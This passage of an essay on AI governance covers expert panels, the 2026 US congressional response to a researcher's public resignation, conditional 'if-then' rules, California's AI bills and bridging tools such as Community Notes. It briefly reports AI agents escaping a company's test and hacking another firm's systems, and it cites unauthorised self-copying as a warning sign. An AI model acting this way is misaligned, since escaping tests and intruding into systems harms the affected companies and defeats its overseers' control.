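| Governments' role in the text | Their nominees give technical feedback | None | They help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries |
| Time between main reports | About a year | About a year | Six to seven years |
| Who settles the findings | The chair and contributing experts | The 40 members | Experts, but governments must approve the summary |

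A six-year reporting cycle would be too slow for AI, because ministers in 2026 would learn little about current models from a report on those of 2020. But working faster has drawbacks too. The UN panel's 40 members finished their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Governments had also failed to agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel with no agreed way to settle disputes.

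The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims only a "broad consensus" in its preliminary report and says that no member need endorse every point. This stops one member from blocking a finding, but readers can't tell who disagreed or about what. The report does explain some disagreements among experts. For example, economists' forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ because they make different assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create.

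Safety and ethics researchers disagree about open models, and the report describes both the benefits and the dangers. Developers in poorer countries have adapted such models to predict crop yields, but nobody can recall a model after its release. The panel says that governments must balance open innovation against common safety tests. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it doesn't say where the balance lies.

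The report covers both communities' concerns, so a reader who had followed only one community would learn something about the other. It warns that developers lack reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous AI. It also describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

Critics and the panel itself have identified gaps. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. A government that copied that definition into law might find it harder to hold a company responsible. Salvaggio concedes that the report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The General Assembly also barred the panel from considering military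 AI. Both assessments concentrate on general-purpose AI, so they include less about specialised software for sorting job applicants or recognising faces, which ethics researchers have studied for years.

The UN report is not independent of the Safety Report either. It cites the Safety Report, and Bengio helps lead both. A minister who treats the same warning in both as separate evidence may be counting some of the evidence twice.

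### What governments have done with the reports

The International AI Safety Report (2026) was published on 3 February to inform the AI Impact Summit that India hosted later that month. The UN panel released its report on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Few delegations could have changed their positions in those five days.

The delegations' statements had little in common. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Japan and Türkiye did not mention them either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law. Access to AI was the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments, according to the article. These differences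 seem to reflect values and interests more than information, because every delegation could read the same report. A country without AI companies has good reason to care most about access, whatever it believes about catastrophic risk.

The Dialogue's co-chairs were more hopeful, and their summary identified areas of broad convergence, with protecting children a prominent theme, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In New York in May 2027, governments will try to turn these areas into common understandings. Calling the panel a failure before then would be premature, since the ozone treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

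The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already shown that it can respond to a shock. After AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, the panel published a brief on loss of control, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

### Whom policymakers trust

Officials who work on catastrophic risk seem to agree with Haas that shocks are important. Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*. Some were civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the UN or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. Many doubted that existing policies were adequate, and several thought that governments would improve them only after a disaster. A UN health official said in early 2020, "if a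 crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

Several interviewees thought the most promising route was outside government. If they were right, that would limit what an expert network could achieve by placing its members in ministries. However, the researchers found the interviewees through personal contacts and interviewed them before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue.

In a more recent survey and interviews, Ebner and colleagues asked experts more directly about trust. The experts considered academic researchers and civil society organisations the most trustworthy and the closest to the public interest, but thought both lacked the power to shape decisions. They ranked companies lowest, citing the profit motive and a lack of transparency. They rated military uses of AI, which the UN panel is not allowed to discuss, as the most severe risk.

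The survey respondents were experts on AI governance rather than a representative group of ministers or legislators, who may trust companies more. The survey also treated researchers as one category, so it can't show whether officials believe safety researchers more than ethics researchers. Experts of every kind now also compete with AI for influence, since US policymakers are as likely to say that AI informs their views as to say that experts do.

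Despite the low trust in companies, governments depend on them more for evidence about AI than they did for evidence about ozone. Scientists at universities and public agencies could measure the stratosphere themselves, so governments didn't have to rely on DuPont's account, whereas AI companies control access to unreleased models and hold much of the evidence about them. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Removing them would make the panel more independent but would also remove some of the people who know most about what the companies are building.

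## How do separate feeds affect negotiation over AI rules?

Separate feeds can block a rule that every group wants, because no group can be sure that the others have seen the same evidence and will act on it. They can also keep two sides from agreeing that a danger has arrived. But in September 2026 politicians from both American parties reacted to the same warning within two days, and by December Congress still had not passed a law in response. Conflicting interests and priorities seem to have been the larger obstacle in that case, and California's two attempts to regulate advanced AI suggest the same.

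### Knowing that the others know

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that people often need common knowledge before they can act together. Someone who hates the government may stay home from a protest for fear that nobody else will turn up. Even if all the neighbours hate the government and know that the others do, each may doubt that the others know how widely the hatred is shared. Public events remove such doubts, since everyone in a crowd can see that everyone else is watching.

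Chwe used the same idea to explain why companies pay so much to advertise during the Super Bowl. Some products, such as a new kind of computer, are worth more to each buyer if many others buy them. Each Super Bowl viewer knows that millions of others saw the same advertisement.

A rule on AI can pose the same problem. Suppose developers, policymakers, users and activists each get 4 if all four groups back a rule. If any group doesn't back it, the rule fails, and those that did get 0 because they spent effort and influence on it. A group that stays out gets 3 whatever the others do. If p is a group's confidence that the other three will all back the rule, backing it is worth 4p on average, so the group should back it only if p is at least 75%.

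Now suppose the case for the rule rests on a new safety test, and no group will back the rule without seeing the result. With separate feeds, each group has a 0.9 probability of seeing it, independently of the others. A group that has seen it can calculate that the other three have all seen it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Backing the rule is then worth 2.92 and staying out is worth 3, so the group stays out. The other groups reason the same way, so the rule fails even when all four have seen the result, which happens about 66% of the time.

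A single broadcast removes the problem if every group knows the others have seen it. Whether the groups see the same news matters more than how often each group sees it. If a broadcast goes out only 60% of the time but always reaches all four groups, each group is less likely to see the result than it was with separate feeds, but any group that sees it can be certain that the others have too.

The groups don't need perfect common knowledge. If each feed had a 91% chance of carrying the result, a group's confidence that all the others had seen it would rise to just over 75%, and the rule could succeed. Adding groups makes agreement harder. With ten groups and a 90% chance for each feed, a group could be only 39% sure that the other nine had all seen the result.

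Shared news still can't guarantee agreement. Groups that expect one another to stay out will all stay out, since a payoff of 3 is better than 0. Some groups may also prefer no rule. If developers got 5 from staying out, because the rule would cut their profits, they would refuse to back it even if they were certain everyone else would.

A very public warning therefore offers a rough test of what is blocking agreement. Agreement should follow soon afterwards if the main obstacle is uncertainty about what others have seen. If conflicting interests are the main obstacle, politicians may make similar speeches but struggle to settle on a rule.

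### The thread that left X

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came close to being such a warning. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, posted seven messages on X accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of readers was smaller. But X shows the count publicly, so readers could see that a huge number of other people had seen the thread too.

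The news soon reached people who don't use X. By the next afternoon, MPR News, a public radio network in Minnesota, had published an Associated Press story about it, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

VandeHei and Allen collected the first reactions from Congress. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, renewed his call for a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, arranged a briefing for his colleagues. Most unexpectedly, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had argued loudly for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

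Earlier warnings from insiders had achieved much less. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) attributes the difference to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who backed Coxon's warning within hours while still working there. That is plausible, because a company can't easily dismiss one of its own senior staff as an outsider who doesn't understand the technology.

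The response can't be attributed to the thread alone, because other things had also changed. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped from a test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and congressional elections were eight weeks away. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were demanding a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. In their letter, they cited the hacking incidents as the reason for urgency.

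### From attention to a standstill

For a few days, agreement looked likely. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Two days later, The News International described Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune as supporters of the same legislation.

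That was premature, because Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had already reported disputes over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible for the bill, had publicly raised concerns.

The senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden the states' own AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

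A senator convinced of the danger could still have opposed such a draft, perhaps because it would cancel stricter rules in their state. A company might support it for the same reason, since one national law is easier to follow than many state laws. More evidence about AI would not settle a dispute over who gets to regulate it.

The most powerful opponents were not in the talks. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the elections. On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition.

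Trump had heard the warnings, because his post replied to them. He argued, mainly on economic and strategic grounds, that strict regulation would bankrupt the industry and that China would do nothing to hold back its own AI. But by using the word "hoax," he also told his supporters that people who warn about AI are dishonest. Members of the echo chambers Nguyen describes learn to dismiss outsiders in the same way. More warnings from the same researchers might not persuade someone who believes they are dishonest.

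Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance of action before the elections had almost gone. The calendar was probably not the only obstacle. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, before the thread, and none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said they did not yet have "bipartisan agreement on that bill", according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The next day, Hawley used a Senate hearing to promote a plan to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. The plan put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).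 Senators disagreed within parties as well as between them, so the different news habits of Democrats and Republicans can't fully explain the standstill.

### A promise made in public

On 29 September, the day news of the standstill broke, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create board committees to review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

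The signing resembled the public ceremonies that interested Chwe. Each executive could see that rivals had made the same promise, and each knew that the others could see it. This shared knowledge helps if every company would take precautions as long as its rivals did. But a company that sees its rivals sign still does not know whether they will keep the promise. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

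Companies and the president signed the agreement that let companies police themselves, while senators could not finish the one that would have let the government block a model. We would expect this if the burden on companies decided the outcome. But not all the companies resisted regulation, and some of their leaders, including Amodei, had publicly called for AI development to slow down.

paddo doubts that information was ever the problem. Amodei said of the thread, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. paddo infers that the disagreement "was never about the facts".

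The exchange suggests that shared facts were not enough. It doesn't show that Amodei preferred no rule, because he may only have been unwilling to slow down alone. He later said that he would be open to a pause if it was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but that this was unlikely, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Someone might say this because they wanted a pause but could not trust rivals, or because they did not want one and expected the condition never to be met.

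### What voters already believed

The thread doesn't seem to have changed many voters' minds. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned. In that survey, 53% already thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after the thread, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so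 this rise could be due to chance.

In the same poll, however, 69% said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

Chwe's theory may explain why politicians reacted so strongly when public opinion had barely moved. A senator may have known that voters were worried about AI without knowing whether colleagues would speak up, and the thread gave all of them the same occasion to do so. This is a guess, because nobody surveyed senators about what they thought their colleagues believed. Politicians facing an election would also have had good reason to comment on such a big story even if they had learned nothing new.

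Voters broadly agreed on what they wanted. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that most Democrats and most Republicans thought it highly important to keep AI under human control and protect workers. But about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. Separate news sources may have contributed to these priorities, but a single poll can't distinguish their influence from that of people's values.

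Disagreement among voters is, however, a poor explanation for the lack of a law on independent safety standards, since 86% supported them. More likely causes include party leaders' control of the timetable, lobbying, and the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate.

### Three bills by December

Congress returned after the elections with more ambitious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills on advanced AI that were under discussion by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

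| Bill | Lead sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Still a discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers would need a licence before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Gives the least detailed instructions |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which is older than Coxon's thread, has clearly changed on this point. When Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, it was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

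The thread and the hacking incidents may have made legislators less willing to cancel state safety laws, but the election results explain the changes to the bills at least as well. Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January, so Democratic sponsors no longer need to offer Republicans as much. The bills changed after all of these events, and nobody has measured whether the warnings or the elections mattered more.

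The White House had moved as well. Hashim and colleagues reported that its "SI Force" had told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, a step the September accord had left voluntary. They wrote that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Trump's "hoax" post therefore did not reliably predict what his officials would do.

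By December, attention had produced partial agreement among the sponsors of three bills, who accepted a similar outline, but none of the bills was law yet. Having three bills creates another coordination problem, because a legislator might be happy with any of them but not know which one colleagues will support. Party leaders might help by supporting one bill, whereas further evidence that AI is dangerous would not help legislators choose among them.

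Members of Congress are also building groups that could help them choose. Newsweek reported that two Democrats and a Republican were forming a House caucus on AI safety. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, wants a joint House and Senate committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Members would then hear the same witnesses together, which would give them more common knowledge than private briefings do.

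Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, expects none of this to work. He wrote that technology executives fund politicians and write the laws that regulate their own companies, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". He offered no evidence that donations had stopped a particular bill. Researchers could test the claim by comparing legislators' votes with their sources of funding, but Congress hasn't yet voted on the three new bills.

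### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the risk

Two sides can agree on a rule without sharing a view of the danger, but very different estimates of the risk can prevent agreement. Suppose a rule would cost each side 10 and prevent a harm that would cost each of them 100. A developer who puts the chance of the harm at 1% expects the rule to save 1, which is less than it costs. An activist who puts the chance at 20% expects it to save 20, so only the activist wants the rule.

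They could instead agree on a rule that applies only after a warning sign, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission. Suppose the harm never happens without the sign, and the rule takes effect soon enough after the sign to prevent the harm. The developer puts the chance of the sign appearing at 5%, and the activist puts it at 50%.

| | Developer | Activist |
|---|---|---|
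| Chance of the harm | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of the warning sign | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of the harm once the sign appears | 20% | 40% |
| Expected gain from a rule that applies now | −9 | +10 |
| Expected gain from a rule that applies after the sign | +0.5 | +15 |

The conditional rule prevents the same harm as the immediate one, but both sides pay for it only if the sign appears. The developer expects to pay 0.5 (5% of 10) and save 1, while the activist expects to pay 5 and save 20, so both gain. The activist even prefers the conditional rule to the immediate one.

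After the sign appears, the developer still thinks the harm is only half as likely as the activist does, but both put the chance above 10%, which is high enough to make the rule worth adopting. A conditional rule could therefore suit people like the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, who still disagreed widely after eight weeks of argument. It does not require the shared priors that Aumann's theorem assumes. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called promises of this kind "if-then commitments" in 2024 and proposed them for AI.

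The deal becomes less attractive if the rule comes too late to prevent all of the harm. The developer gains only if acting after the sign prevents more than half of the harm. If acting then prevents less than three-quarters, the activist would rather have the immediate rule. Some AI dangers might also develop too fast to leave useful time between the sign and the harm.

The developer expects to gain only 0.5 from the deal, so it would be better off without one if the chance of a false alarm, where someone triggers the rule without a real sign, were above about 5%. The activist gains nothing if the developer can always deny that the sign has appeared. Both sides therefore care a great deal about who decides whether it has.

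Separate feeds can break the deal at this point, as reactions to the summer's hacking incidents suggest. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. That same week, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. If Congress had passed a rule in 2025 that would apply once an AI system had "escaped human control", its supporters could have said that this had now happened, and its opponents could have replied that an accident during a company's own test did not count. People who had read only one side's account might have suspected the other side of cheating.

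Conflicting interests can cause the same dispute even among people with identical information, because the side that the rule would burden has a reason to deny that the sign has appeared. That side will often see the sign first because of the observation gap. Negotiators can reduce both problems by defining the sign precisely and choosing a judge before anyone knows whom the decision will favour. They would also need to protect employees who report a sign that their company would rather hide. The UN's scientific panel could not be the judge under its present mandate.

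### Two California bills

California's legislature passed two bills on advanced AI, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Between the two decisions, an expert group commissioned by Newsom published a report.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Companies must write, follow and publish one | Companies must write, follow and publish one |
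| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Companies may not release them | No ban |
| Emergency shutdown | Companies must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum fine | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

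In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous in sensitive uses. He also argued that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. He then asked for such evidence from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment.

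The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside assessment, but did not support or oppose any bill. The next month, Wiener added transparency and reporting duties to SB 53 and credited the report's recommendations.

The report could have helped by giving both sides a source they trusted. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had supported SB 1047, while Li had publicly argued that it would harm universities and small companies. People who had opposed the bill could not easily dismiss a report that Li had helped to lead.

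The two sides had also been circulating different accounts of what SB 1047 would do. Some of its opponents in the investment industry warned that it could send software developers to prison. Wiener replied that only people who deliberately lied to the state about their safety plans could face prison, and he later removed the criminal penalty. A founder who heard only the warning and an activist who heard only the reply would have had different beliefs about what the bill would do. Lobbying and separate feeds are not fully separate explanations, because the warning came from people with money at stake and lobbyists write some of what people read.

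SB 53 also required much less of companies, which could explain why it succeeded even if nobody's beliefs had changed. In the warning-sign example, the developer who put the chance of harm at 1% would accept a rule that prevented the harm and cost less than 1, even without new evidence. Newsom's signature on a less demanding bill is therefore weak evidence that he or the companies had become more worried about AI.

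The companies' behaviour fits this explanation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after Wiener had weakened it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the largest companies fought it less hard. By then several of them had promised to publish safety plans and had signed a European code of practice with similar duties, so SB 53 would require little more of them. Newsom also knew by then that Congress was not about to stop states from regulating AI, since the Senate had rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1.

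The law kept transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection but dropped outside assessment, although the experts recommended it and an earlier draft of SB 53 required audits. If the experts' evidence alone had decided the matter, outside assessment would probably have survived. The report seems to have supplied a list of measures that both sides could discuss, and the cost to companies seems to have influenced which of them became law. This conclusion is tentative because several things changed at once between the two bills.

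The bills now before Congress could be a better test because they would let the government block a model, which SB 53 does not do. If one passes, lower demands on companies can't explain it, but the change of majority could.

SB 53 may also help future negotiators agree on whether a warning sign has appeared, because it makes companies report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Officials will learn about some events they otherwise wouldn't have heard about. But the public will see only a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies, so officials and activists will still have different evidence.

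## What brings divided groups closer to a shared assessment?

Moderated discussion has the best record of bringing opinions closer together, although nearly all the evidence comes from party politics and other public issues, not AI. Changing people's feeds shows them a wider range of content but seldom changes their beliefs. Ranking systems can find statements that opposing camps both accept, but they are slow and leave most misleading claims uncorrected. Wider access to evidence about AI models would reduce the observation gap most directly, but nobody knows whether it would also bring risk estimates closer together.

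These remedies address different steps in the process by which separate news feeds can prevent agreement, so a remedy can work as intended and still leave groups far apart.

### Showing people the other side

In the best-known test of more varied exposure, seeing messages from the other side did not bring Republicans and Democrats closer. For the study, published in 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted politicians and commentators from the opposing side. Republicans who followed a liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed a conservative account moved slightly to the left, but chance could explain that change.

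One explanation for why views harden, based on Nguyen's account of echo chambers, is that people who distrust a source may treat its messages as confirmation of their own views. Another is that politicians write posts to rally their supporters, so their posts poorly represent the other side's arguments. The later experiments on Facebook, YouTube and X mostly found small changes in opinion or none, so hardening is probably not the usual result.

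In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed people's feeds without asking them to follow opponents. For a month, 2,142 frequent YouTube users ran a browser extension that recorded what they saw. During two of those weeks, the extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a background tab for some users, so YouTube's software treated them as viewers of such news. Other users saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change.

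The background videos led YouTube to recommend more news. People watched more of it, and what they watched became less one-sided, especially among conservatives. The banner had no detectable effect, and even the background videos did not detectably change the accuracy of people's beliefs, their hostility towards the other party or their support for democratic norms.

Two weeks of general news is weak evidence about what a year of balanced AI coverage would do. The difference between the banner and the background videos may be more useful evidence. It suggests that urging AI researchers to read more widely may achieve little, whereas changing what a newsletter or an assistant shows them by default could at least change what they see. Pushing hostile posts down the feed on X made people feel slightly warmer towards their opponents, so changing feeds may do more to reduce distrust than to change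 estimates of a risk.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X, looks for corrections that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging. It works in five steps:

1. A volunteer writes a short note that adds context to a post that may be misleading.
2. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
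3. Software compares all the ratings and gives each rater and each note a position on a single line. Raters who judge notes alike end up close together.
4. The software estimates how helpful the note is after setting aside the approval that the raters' positions would predict.
5. X publishes the note under the post if that estimate is high enough and the note does not lean too far to one side.

The core of the system is a formula for predicting each rating:

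predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the generosity of rater u, who may call most notes helpful or hardly any.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of the line and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the helpfulness of note n that remains once the other terms have accounted for what they can.

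The software chooses values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks.

Suppose the raters are AI engineers, all at position +1, and activists, all at −1, and that μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. These numbers are invented, and X does not sort raters by profession. If we ignore the penalty for now, two notes would score as follows.

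| | Engineers' average rating | Activists' average rating | i_n | f_n | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

If 90 of the 100 raters are engineers, 90% of raters find Note A helpful. X would have published it under the majority rule it used until February 2022, which had a threshold of 84% according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Under the new formula, the engineers' position accounts for much of their approval, so i_n stays at 0.2 even if another thousand engineers approve.

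The penalty makes the test harder for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Note B would therefore need 36 ratings before its i_n reached 0.40. This protects against a few friends promoting a bad note, but it also delays good notes.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Community Notes is fairly good at choosing which posts to correct, but it misses most of them. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Of the posts Grok rated inaccurate, 7.0% carried a published note, compared with 1.6% of those it rated accurate. The 1.6% is not an error rate for Community Notes, because Grok makes mistakes and some notes on accurate posts corrected a misleading framing or an outdated detail.

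X published about 11% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256), according to Laprevotte. Many of the others had too few ratings. About a third of the unpublished notes that failed only the test for i_n would have passed with more ratings like the ones they had.

Published notes also tend to come late, on average 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours, according to research that Bertani and colleagues cite. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received a note in spring 2023 with similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Because many reposts came before the note, the reduction over the post's whole life was only 11.6%.

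Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes X has already published. Used alongside the current system on the same data, this rule would have published 39% more notes. But it would also have made it easier to get notes published through manipulation. In Laprevotte's tests, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

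A system like this could help with AI news, for instance by finding a safety-test summary that both developers and activists consider fair. But it would have to identify which disagreement to bridge. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that the single scale X uses represents mainly the political left and right. They found a second division, largely independent of the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that caused little political disagreement, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on this second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

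Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of those unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. The finding still matters for AI, because neither the split between safety and ethics researchers nor distrust of AI companies follows party lines. A note that left-wing and right-wing voters both liked might appeal only to people who trust OpenAI. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content policies, raised a similar concern in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), advising Meta to be extremely cautious about introducing its own version of the system in countries whose divisions do not fit on a single spectrum.

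Bridging also hides any statement that only one camp accepts, even if it is true. A correct early warning about a model could stay hidden because developers rated it unhelpful. A bridging system therefore suits summaries of settled evidence better than new claims, for which some separation between groups can be useful.

### When agreement is only conformity

None of these studies tested whether the raters came to believe the same things. But Bertani and colleagues found that raters became less sharply divided into two camps after X dropped the majority rule, even though a larger share of their judgements of one another were negative. The same was true of raters who took part both before and after the change. However, other things were changing on X too, so the new formula may not have been the cause.

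Another of X's rules suggests that camps can also fade for a less welcome reason, which is that people are rewarded for matching the outcome. In September 2022, X began scoring raters by how often they matched the final verdict on a note, and newcomers needed a high enough score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that raters in the smaller camp then moved towards the majority. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

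Alimohammadi and colleagues think that people were anticipating the verdict rather than changing their minds. The data can't rule out a real change of opinion, but the incentive to conform was strong. An expert panel on AI would create the same incentive if it chose members by how often they had agreed with its past conclusions. Its reports might become more unanimous without becoming more accurate, and a minister couldn't tell the difference.

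### Talking it through

Moderated discussion can change people's opinions. In the 2019 experiment America in One Room, the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 randomly selected American voters for a long weekend to discuss five major political issues. Compared with a control group, the participants moved closer together in their policy views and became much less hostile towards the other party. About a year later, they still voted differently from the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, so it does not show that the participants' opinions stayed close.

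In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cheaper method than bringing 500 people together in one place. They used a language model called the Habermas Machine as a mediator. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. The model drafts several joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticise that statement, and the model revises it.

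More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in these experiments. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided after the discussion. Tessler and colleagues measured this change at the end of the sessions, so it may not have lasted. Participants communicated only through the model, which may limit how much trust the method can build. In Nguyen's example, Derek Black began to reconsider after getting to know someone over many dinners.

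Neither experiment was about the danger of advanced AI. In 2023, Stanford University and Meta ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in four countries, but it focused on how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should use a person's earlier conversations.

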